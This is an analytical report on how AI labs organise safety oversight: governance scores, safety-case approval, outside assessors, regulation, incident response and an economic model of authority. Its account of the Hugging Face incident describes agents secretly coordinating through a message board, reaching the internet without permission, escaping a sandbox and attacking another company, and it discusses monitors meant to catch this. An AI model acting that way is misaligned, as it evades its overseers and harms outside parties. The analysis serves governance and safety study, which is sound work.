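The most detailed comparison of these rules comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed every score. A score of 0 per cent meant that a framework did not mention the practice, 50 per cent meant a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent meant the highest possible standard.

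| Governance criterion | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 75%: Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Four more at 50% or above; xAI and Cohere 10% |
| Management risk committee | 90%: G42 | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, nine at 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75%: Anthropic | Three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| Committee advising management | 90%: OpenAI | Meta and Naver 25%, Anthropic 10% |
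| Challenge to management | 50%: OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA | Anthropic and Meta 25%, seven at 10% or below |
| Internal audit | 50%: Microsoft | Four at 10% or 25%; seven, including OpenAI, at 0% |
| Board risk committee | 90%: OpenAI and Naver | Anthropic 25%, nine at 10% or below |

Most of these companies have written down how they decide whether a model goes ahead, but far fewer have appointed someone to challenge the people who decide. The decision rules are also weakly worded. Most companies write that they "may consider" steps such as a pause, and it is often unclear who has a veto. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's officer belonged to the first or second line of defence.

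G42, the Emirati company that scored 90 per cent, has a framework that sets up a board of its general counsel and its heads of responsible AI and technology risk. The score needs some caution because SaferAI helped to write that framework, a connection that Stelling and colleagues disclosed. They also scored only what the companies had published, so their scores could miss both strong private practices and broken promises. Their score for Anthropic covers version 2.2 of its policy, not the February rewrite.

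The median company scored 20 per cent on governance as a whole, but a company that adopted the best provision from each of the others would have scored 75 per cent. This was the widest gap in any part of the frameworks. Labs can appoint an auditor without a scientific breakthrough, so the low scores reflect what their leaders have chosen to do or publish.

### Boards for internal use and for ethics

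A lab could also give the decision to a committee. For models used inside the lab, Stix and colleagues proposed an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Having two bodies would let a lab separate the staff who handle daily access requests from the people who review their decisions.

Such a board would have to work quickly. If the coding programme saves a checkpoint every day and the board meets every two weeks, 14 checkpoints accumulate between meetings, and a request that arrives at a random time waits a week on average. Since approving each checkpoint would be impractical, the board could approve limits in advance, such as which tools a model may use and what monitoring it needs, and require a new decision before anyone exceeds them.

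An ethics board is usually further from daily work. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers such a board's responsibilities, legal form, membership and resources, and whether its decisions should bind the company. Google and Meta made very different choices. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and closed it little more than a week later, after protests about its membership. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the board's funding.

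The Oversight Board reviews posts that anyone can read, whereas an ethics board at an AI lab would depend on staff to tell it about an unreleased model. The ethics board could sensibly decide whether the lab should build a system for military use, but it would be a poor judge of whether a model scoring 31 per cent on cyberattack tasks might reach 40 per cent with better tools.

### Who approves a safety case

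Safety-critical industries used safety cases to justify deploying systems long before AI labs adopted them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan noted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies the idea earlier in development, to the RL runs that produce a model.

The three approvers are a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. All are senior executives of the company that wants the run, and two of them lead research. But any one of them can refuse, so the head of safety can block the run without persuading the others. This gives the head of safety more power over a run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a launch.

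Extra vetoes help only if the reviewers can see the problem. Suppose a run has a dangerous flaw, and each of three reviewers independently has a 50 per cent chance of noticing it if the safety case includes the evidence. When the evidence is included, at least one reviewer will notice the flaw 87.5 per cent of the time. If the evidence is included only 60 per cent of the time, the reviewers will catch the flaw in 0.6 × 0.875, or about 53 per cent, of such runs. A fourth reviewer would raise this to about 56 per cent. Keeping three reviewers but including the evidence 90 per cent of the time would raise it to about 79 per cent.

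The dissent report could supply some of the missing evidence. Its writer would need access to the run's raw results, and protection if their next promotion might otherwise depend on the training team.

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI accepts that AI developers will struggle to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that fully implementing the proposal would be a large improvement but might still not be enough.

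Altman and Brockman later proposed something similar for the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were sufficient whenever a model was about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open who would enforce the thresholds. They favoured a measure based partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI uses internal code to calculate the values it publishes for this measure, so outsiders cannot verify them. An enforcer who had to rely on a company's own measurements would be in much the same position as NASA's safety staff in 2003.

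### Assessors from outside

Outside assessors have separate employers, a protection that no lab employee has. METR also refuses payment for its risk assessments, though labs give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026 show how much assessors can still depend on the company they assess.

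The agreements give outside evaluators less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams in many cases, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

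OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Until OpenAI fired him, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

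The terms differ between the four groups. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove findings because they are unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may publish that it refused. These terms are better than anything in the 12 published frameworks, all of which scored zero on a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

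thezvi also pointed out that none of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is the job of the third line of defence, and OpenAI's framework scored zero on internal audit.

### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring an independent function. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to divide responsibility for severe risks into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At least one senior executive must take charge of support and monitoring, and that executive may not also run the core business activities that could produce the risk, such as research and product development. The assurance role goes to somebody such as a head of internal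 audit.

OpenAI has put safety and research under one vice-president, Mia Glaese. Under this rule, she could not fill the monitoring role if she also ran research that produces severe risks, though OpenAI could comply by giving the role to another executive. In its public summary for European regulators, OpenAI assigns oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary but names no executive for the monitoring role.

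California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance and their internal use of models. It does not require an independent risk officer or an outside audit, but it protects employees who work on the most serious risks when they report dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which could encourage companies to promise less. Stelling and colleagues noted that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and its amended form closely follows the Californian model.

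On paper, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, goes further than the Californian law. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, Forbes reported in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the accord.

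### How independent functions fail

Separating evaluators from the teams they check can keep them from learning about problems. Suppose an engineer on the coding programme notices the model doing something odd in 3 of 100 attempts. An evaluator on his own team may help him find the cause, but telling an evaluator who can stop the run may delay his colleagues by two weeks over what turns out to be a fault in the test. The more power an evaluator has to stop work, the more reason he has to wait until he is sure before telling her, and by then the model may be finished.

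Over time this caution can turn into hostility, with engineers answering only what the evaluator asks and the evaluator demanding more documents in response. American aviation reduced a similar problem by separating the agency that collects reports from the one that punishes pilots. Since 1976, pilots have sent confidential accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A lab could let staff report odd results to a group that has no power over the run, as long as that group passes on reports of serious danger. Some engineers would still keep quiet, because a small team can often guess who reported a problem.

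Checkers can make sure that every form is complete even when they lack information or standing. The British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* that the three lines of defence had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money, and that much of the system had become a box-ticking exercise. This is compatible with the studies of American banks, which suggest that powerful risk officers did some good, because many banks had the right functions but gave the people in them too little power.

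Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had not done its job properly either. At an AI lab, a safety case written after everyone has accepted the launch date could easily become the same kind of exercise. Even a careful auditor may have too narrow a task. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised roughly yearly third-party reviews, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, and did not require the reviewer to judge whether the safeguards worked.

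The people who build the model may also take less care once someone else has the job of stopping it. Suppose the capability team catches 80 per cent of dangerous faults by itself. An independent evaluator who catches half of the rest brings the total to 90 per cent. If the team then relies on her and catches only 50 per cent, the total falls to 75 per cent, which is less than the team caught without her. With these figures, she makes the lab safer only if the team still catches more than 60 per cent by itself.

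NASA's rules guard against this by keeping the programme manager responsible for safety even when a technical authority has agreed to a decision. The manager must formally accept the risk, and where human safety is at stake, the people who would bear the risk must also consent. OpenAI's plan for performance reviews has a similar aim. The reviews would count safety cases and how a run's leaders respond to incidents, IT之家 reported. The effect would depend on how often people lost a bonus or promotion over a poor safety case when they would otherwise have earned it for a successful model.

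## Do safety staff learn of problems in time to change anything?

Some people want safety staff embedded in capability teams because, they say, staff who work apart from those teams deliver their findings late. Others prefer a separate department, arguing that evaluators who work closely with engineers accept their reassurances too readily. Both can be right, since a finding has to arrive in time and someone then has to insist on it.

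Suppose a lab's models develop 10 serious faults in a year. An evaluator in a separate department finds 5 of them early enough to fix and reports all 5. An evaluator who sits with the engineers finds 8 in time, but her colleagues may talk her out of reporting some. If they talk her out of 2, she still reports 6, and the lab is better off having her there. If they talk her out of 4, she reports only 4, and the lab would have done better with the evaluator in the separate department.

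### A timing test

A lab can fix a problem in a model before the planned launch only if it has time to finish the evaluation, decide what to do and make the repair. Otherwise, it can delay the launch or release the model with the fault, perhaps adding a filter or restricting who may use it.

Suppose that in the invented lab an evaluation takes 5 working days, the decision takes 1 and the repair takes 14, for a total of 20. If the evaluator receives the model 30 working days before launch, the lab can finish the repair with 10 days to spare. If she receives it 7 working days before launch, the lab decides on day 6 and has 1 day left, which is 13 fewer than the repair needs.

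The repaired model also needs a new test, which brings the total to 25 days. If the fault is still there, a second decision, repair and test bring the total to 45 days. A 30-day window therefore allows only one repair attempt, but the evaluator and the engineers may need several.

These totals leave out the time it takes to pass a finding along. A warning that went through four links in the safety department, plus one question and its answer, took 12 working days. With two links it took 6. Adding those days to the original 20 gives 32 for a department that sends everything through its head and 26 for an embedded evaluator, so of these two, only the embedded evaluator's finding leads to a repair within 30 days. A department that lets the evaluator and the engineer talk directly needs little more than 20. If only 7 days are available, none of these arrangements leaves enough time for the repair.

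The complaint that safety staff are too far from the capability team is therefore strongest when the window before launch is about six weeks, and when the safety department forbids direct contact. Testing earlier helps more than embedding safety staff in the capability team. If an evaluator tests a checkpoint eight weeks before launch, there is time for a repair whichever team she works in, though she must also test the final model, which will have changed. Embedded staff are more likely to hear that a useful checkpoint exists, but a lab could also require its capability team to send one to the safety department every week.

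### How long testers have had

Published accounts suggest that some of OpenAI's testing periods have been too short for anything but quick fixes. Meyer's sources said that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o in May 2024. According to The Verge, an anonymous OpenAI representative told the Washington Post that the company had compressed the safety review into one week. The representative said this was not the best way to do it and that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety.

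Both statements could be true. Staff may have run every test they had planned and still had no time to act on a bad result. With the invented lab's figures, nine days would leave three days for the repair, and seven would leave one.

Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, down from several months. The article drew on accounts from eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which launched in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would have ended long before then.

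OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could help testers miss fewer problems, because a program can run thousands of attempts overnight, but it does less to address the complaint that findings come too late. If automation cut the invented lab's evaluation from 5 days to 1, the full sequence would still take 16 days, because the repair takes most of the time. In a 7-day window, the lab would have four more days to repair the model, which might be enough for a better filter but not for the full repair.

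All these accounts are about one company, and most come from people who were unhappy with it. They also describe the final review, and a lab that had already tested checkpoints for months could manage with a short one. Even so, the pressure has probably not eased, since OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in July 2026 that release cycles had become shorter.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

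In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) studied a similar problem among employees who work on AI ethics at technology companies. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who did this work or had done it within the previous three years. The interviewees came from eight companies, five that sold mainly to businesses and three in social media. Most were engineers or product managers, and 21 were full-time employees. The interviews took place between February and July 2023 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Ahlawat sorted the answers into themes, and Winecoff checked the themes by applying them to some of the same interviews.

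Most of these people had no formal right to know what product teams were planning. They learned of new products through friendships, workshops and what one researcher called "folk knowledge". One applied scientist's team had joined its last few projects at different stages of development, with different access and resources each time. When product teams cooperated, it was often because a member happened to care about fairness and had time to help. Ethics staff who had better information about product plans could choose their work according to risk.

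These findings support embedding, but the same interviews support the worry about pliability. Because the ethics staff had no authority over products, they presented their concerns as matters of legal compliance or product quality. This often worked, but it left out harms that no regulator had asked about and no customer would notice. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics". An evaluator who depends on a product team's goodwill may likewise learn to raise only the problems the team is willing to hear about.

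Two earlier studies found similar problems. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). In Ahlawat and colleagues' summary, the main obstacles were weak decision-making structures with no accountability and a habit of choosing projects haphazardly in reaction to events. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, is based on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and their concerns were hard to express in the metrics that companies used to reward staff. Frequent reorganisations also broke the relationships they relied on to learn what was going on, so people who raised problems often did so at personal risk.

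An embedded evaluator learns of problems early when engineers know her and tell her about them. Labs that change their structure every year or two risk losing this advantage, because a reorganisation can separate her from those engineers even if it moves her closer to the model.

None of the three studies shows how often a late finding failed to change a product. They record what ethics staff remembered and were willing to tell researchers, but not the product teams' accounts. Ahlawat and colleagues also recruited some participants through personal networks and recommendations, which may have favoured people with similar experiences.

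Like these ethics staff, safety staff at AI labs depend on other people for access, usually cannot order a fix, and often warn about harms that have not happened yet. Ahlawat and colleagues found that such speculative harms were hard to communicate to product teams.

But a lab has a few large models, while a social media company may have hundreds of features, so an evaluator rarely has to search for the product to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires tests before deployment, while many of the ethics staff had no fixed place in the release process. Evaluators and alignment researchers often have the same training as the capability team, which should make engineers more willing to listen to them. The studies are probably a fair guide to voluntary safety work, such as checking whether a training task rewards cheating, but a poorer guide to required tests before launch.

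### Who saw the signs before the Hugging Face attack

Safety staff sometimes need to learn of a problem before a model would reach launch review. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch review would have caught the danger in time. Staff had to act before the model did harm during testing, and they could not know when that would be.

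OpenAI described the organisational side of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, at greater length, in its technical report. On four occasions, staff saw signs that agents were acting outside their limits.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What followed | Distance from the attack of 11–13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team, which OpenAI does not name | OpenAI has not published what the team did | About 46 days before |
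| 27 June | Responders, after an alert from a security monitoring tool | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after an alert and an outage | They took the affected service offline and tightened access; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Security staff, after another alert | They stopped the evaluation and found the link with Hugging Face on 20 July | 6 days after |

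In late May the internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for each other. It also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and found the message board again. But the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

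Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet, but only one team knew. The people who decided in July whether to restart the evaluations did not have the information that team had seen six weeks earlier.

The first sign came on 26 May, early enough under the timing test for almost any response. A lab working at the invented lab's speeds could have evaluated, decided and repaired within 20 working days, and more than 30 remained before the attack. The sign on 27 June left 14 calendar days, too few for that repair but plenty for stopping the evaluation. Even on 5 July, staff could still have kept the evaluations off until somebody had explained the agents' behaviour. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which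 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also quoted.

The May sighting was especially valuable because the models were still in training. OpenAI later found that, during training that contributed to the main model, severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common and agents had increasingly probed their surroundings in ways they should not have. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded this probing. An alignment researcher who heard about the message board in May might have looked for the tasks that encouraged this behaviour and changed them, whereas by July the only quick remedy was to stop the agents.

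### Who owned the response

OpenAI treated the events of 5 July as a security incident. Its responders found that intruders, which were the company's own models, had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders followed normal security practice by removing the intruders' access, repairing the service and telling its supplier about the flaw. This closed the route but did not explain why the models had used it, and OpenAI ran the same models again in the repaired evaluation two days later.

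OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising it can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour). The company promised to set out which signs staff must escalate, which teams must join a response, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. It probably would not have needed to promise all this if staff had already been clear about who made these decisions. OpenAI says only that it is building on an existing incident plan, so some of these rules may have existed without covering this kind of case.

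OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The published accounts don't identify who could have stopped the evaluation over alignment concerns.

Better contact among safety specialists would have helped here. The team that saw the message board in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July each had part of the evidence. If they had all answered to one head of safety who received every such report, someone would have had a better chance of connecting that evidence. This favours the department, or at least one manager who receives reports from every specialism. OpenAI has not said where the team that first saw the behaviour belonged. If it was embedded in research, the case also shows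 the value of placing safety staff close to researchers, because that team noticed the behaviour before any alarm went off.

This case doesn't show how well the merged structure that OpenAI adopted that month works. Wired reported the merger of safety and research on 10 July and the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but staff had seen the earlier signs under the old structure. Critics who blame the merger have the order of events wrong, as would anyone who claimed that it had solved the problem.

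### When agents move faster than a report

METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) after six days of work on OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, an agent set up a new message board on 8 July, after the repair wiped out the old one. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. About 1,200 used it over the following days, and 700 joined the attack.

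No chain of command works that fast. If someone in the invented lab had raised the alarm on Wednesday 8 July, the warning would have reached the engineer on Thursday through two links, or on the following Monday through four, and the attack began on Saturday. The embedded evaluator's warning would have arrived in time only if she had noticed the problem on the first day, and the engineer would still have had to act before the weekend.

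OpenAI's remedy relies instead on automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning and their actions. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Before the attack, this monitoring had concentrated on models that employees used for coding, not on research workloads. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company refined its monitoring after studying what the agents had done. The page would also have given much less warning than the internal team's observation did in May.

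The monitors help with sudden danger, but someone still has to follow up the small oddities that appear weeks earlier. An urgent alert is a good reason to stop a run, but it leaves an alignment researcher no time to change how the model was trained.

Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's account of who knew what. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of its safeguards or its own investigation. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators could not examine how staff had responded in May and June. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August to fill gaps the investigators had pointed out.

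Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report left out its employees' reasoning. That omission makes it hard to learn from the incident how to organise safety staff, because the right fix depends on why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June. They may have thought strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test, lacked the authority to stop the evaluation, or expected trouble if they delayed it. A lab would fix the first problem with training, the second with a clear rule on who can stop an evaluation, and the third with protection for the people who make that decision.

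### Warnings that reached executives

In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could launch on time. The two employees said that the company added no security measures in response.

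The New York Times saw the messages, so this is better evidence than recollection alone, but the senders are anonymous and the full exchange is not public. It isn't clear whether these employees were safety staff or where they worked. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development.

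If the report is accurate, the warning came months early and reached people who could act on it without a manager in between to soften it, so organisational distance did not delay it. The two employees put an unwelcome concern in writing, so the evidence doesn't suggest that they were easily pressured. The executives considered more monitoring but chose to keep to the launch schedule. Moving the employees to another team would have made little difference unless it had also given them some control over the tests.

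Frenkel and colleagues also reported, citing two OpenAI employees, that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and that the company dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. These accounts are hard to assess without knowing how many warnings OpenAI received and how many it acted on. A large company gets many warnings, and reporters hear mostly about those that proved right.

An outsider's experience is better evidence that personal contact helps. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation told the newspaper that their report went unanswered in OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme. It reached the right engineers after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly, and they responded well. An embedded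 evaluator already has such friends, but a lab that depends on friendships will miss warnings from people without those connections.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment. He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

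The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of the 80 incidents were necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested any of the allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that Bonta's office says the true scale is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

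OpenAI disputes this account. Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

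The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack, though both accounts say it did so only after the attack was over. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack days later. OpenAI's technical report says the discovery began with an internal alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI staff then worked with Hugging Face to compare stolen credentials and recognised the connection.

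The right remedy depends on whether staff missed the warning signs or leaders ignored them. If staff missed them because nobody had combined what three groups knew, a shared manager or a common log of odd behaviour could help. If leaders understood the signs and carried on, a lab would need someone with the authority to overrule them. OpenAI's report mostly supports the first explanation, while the emails described by the New York Times give some support to the second. Internal messages from May to July could show how much each contributed, and the lawsuit may make some of those messages public.

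The complaint alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes when an agent got out of its sandbox during the training run of 20 September, which led to the company's 11-day halt. It also alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically, and that it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. If the allegations are correct, OpenAI learned of the problem in time but took at least four times as long as planned to intervene.

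## Does a formal right to stop a release decide whether it is stopped?

OpenAI's staff had instructions to pause the 20 September run if they could not rule out a danger, but the run continued. Many proposals for safer labs would give more people such instructions, or a veto. These rights may have little effect if the people who hold them don't know enough to use them.

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem mathematically, with a principal who starts with the formal right to decide and an agent who works for her. In an AI lab, the leaders are the principal and the safety staff are the agent.

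### Who decides when leaders hold the right

Suppose the lab must choose between launching a model now, launching it with an extra filter, and delaying it for retraining. At first, neither leaders nor safety staff know how each option would turn out, but both know that an uninformed choice could go badly. Both then investigate. Leaders learn the consequences of every option with probability E, and safety staff with probability e. Each side's probability rises with its effort.

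If the leaders find out what each option would lead to, they pick the one they like best, whatever the safety staff recommend. If only the safety staff find out, they recommend their own favourite and the leaders approve it, because the leaders could easily choose something worse by themselves. The safety staff then have real authority without any formal right. The probability of this is (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the leaders find out and e is the probability that the safety staff do.

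The table shows the result when safety staff find out 70 per cent of the time.

| | Leaders seldom find out (E = 0.3) | Leaders usually find out (E = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders choose for themselves | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Safety staff decide in effect | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Neither side finds out | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |

The safety staff decide three and a half times as often when the leaders are poorly informed, even though the leaders hold the same formal right in both columns.

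Leaders approve the recommendation only because they and the safety staff want some of the same things. Aghion and Tirole measure this overlap with a number between 0 and 1. If the leaders' best option is worth 100 to them and the overlap is 0.6, the safety staff's preferred option is worth 60 to the leaders on average, which is still better than doing nothing. If leaders came to believe that the safety staff's preferred option would usually cost them money, they would stop approving it.

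### Why the prospect of being overruled reduces effort

Safety staff gain most from an investigation when leaders follow their recommendation. When leaders learn the facts for themselves more often, they also overrule the staff more often, so the staff gain less from investigating.

Suppose the safety staff value getting their way at 1, and finding out with probability e takes them e²/2 in effort. Their best choice is then e = 1 − E. When E is 0.3, they choose 0.7, the figure in the table. When E is 0.8, they choose 0.2 and decide 4 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2). The table shows 14 per cent because it assumes that they keep e at 0.7.

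The lab as a whole can also end up knowing less. If the leaders' chance of finding out (E) is 0.3 and the safety staff's (e) is 0.7, at least one side finds out 79 per cent of the time. If the leaders raise their chance to 0.5, the safety staff cut theirs to 0.5, and the figure falls to 75 per cent. Under these assumptions, the lab ends up better informed than it was at the start only if the leaders raise their chance above 0.7. An executive who takes a moderate interest in safety reviews, and overrules a few of them, could therefore do some harm.

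Leaders can avoid this by giving the formal right to the safety staff. Suppose the leaders' favourite option is worth half as much to the staff as the staff's own favourite, and the leaders still find out 30 per cent of the time. The staff now do best with e at 0.85, and they decide whenever they find out. The leaders lose control of those decisions and, in the full model, also put less effort into investigating. One reason to give an evaluator a veto, even if her judgement is no better than an executive's, is that she will test more thoroughly when she knows nobody can set the result aside.

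The effect is probably weaker in a real lab, because many safety staff want to prevent harm and would test a model carefully even if executives often overruled them. But evaluators also have to choose which small oddities to spend a week investigating, and they may well skip the kinds that have never changed a decision.

In the model, the safety staff may also have a clue, before anyone investigates, that would help the leaders look in the right place. Sharing it makes the leaders more likely to find out, and so to overrule the staff. The staff therefore gain from sharing only if the leaders' favourite is worth more to them than a fraction e of their own favourite. If e is 0.7, they would share the clue when the leaders' favourite is worth 0.8 times as much to them as their own, and withhold it when it is worth 0.5 times as much. Someone whom the leaders cannot overrule loses nothing by sharing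 the clue.

The same result fits the engineer who hesitates to report odd behaviour to an evaluator with the power to stop his run.

### Where a lab differs from the model

In the model, nothing happens if neither side finds out, but a lab with an announced launch date will probably launch anyway. On the figures in the table's left-hand column, it would launch without either side having found out 21 per cent of the time.

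When the release team recommends a launch and the safety staff recommend a delay, lab executives who understand neither argument must decide which group to believe. Real authority goes to the group they trust more or, if they trust both equally, to the group whose advice is easier to follow.

Time pressure makes this worse. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, leaders investigate a proposal only after receiving it. The sooner the opportunity will pass, the more briefly they check the proposal and the more likely they are to approve it unseen. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the subordinate who made the proposal therefore has more real authority. In the last week before a launch, the head of the release team is usually the one making the proposal.

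The largest difference is that people in the model either learn everything about the options or learn nothing, so they never dispute the evidence. In the invented lab, both managers knew the coding model's score on the cyberattack tasks but disagreed about how far better tools would raise it. Neither had a reason to defer, because neither knew more. When both sides have the facts and still disagree, whoever holds the formal right decides, so the right matters more in such disputes than the formula implies.

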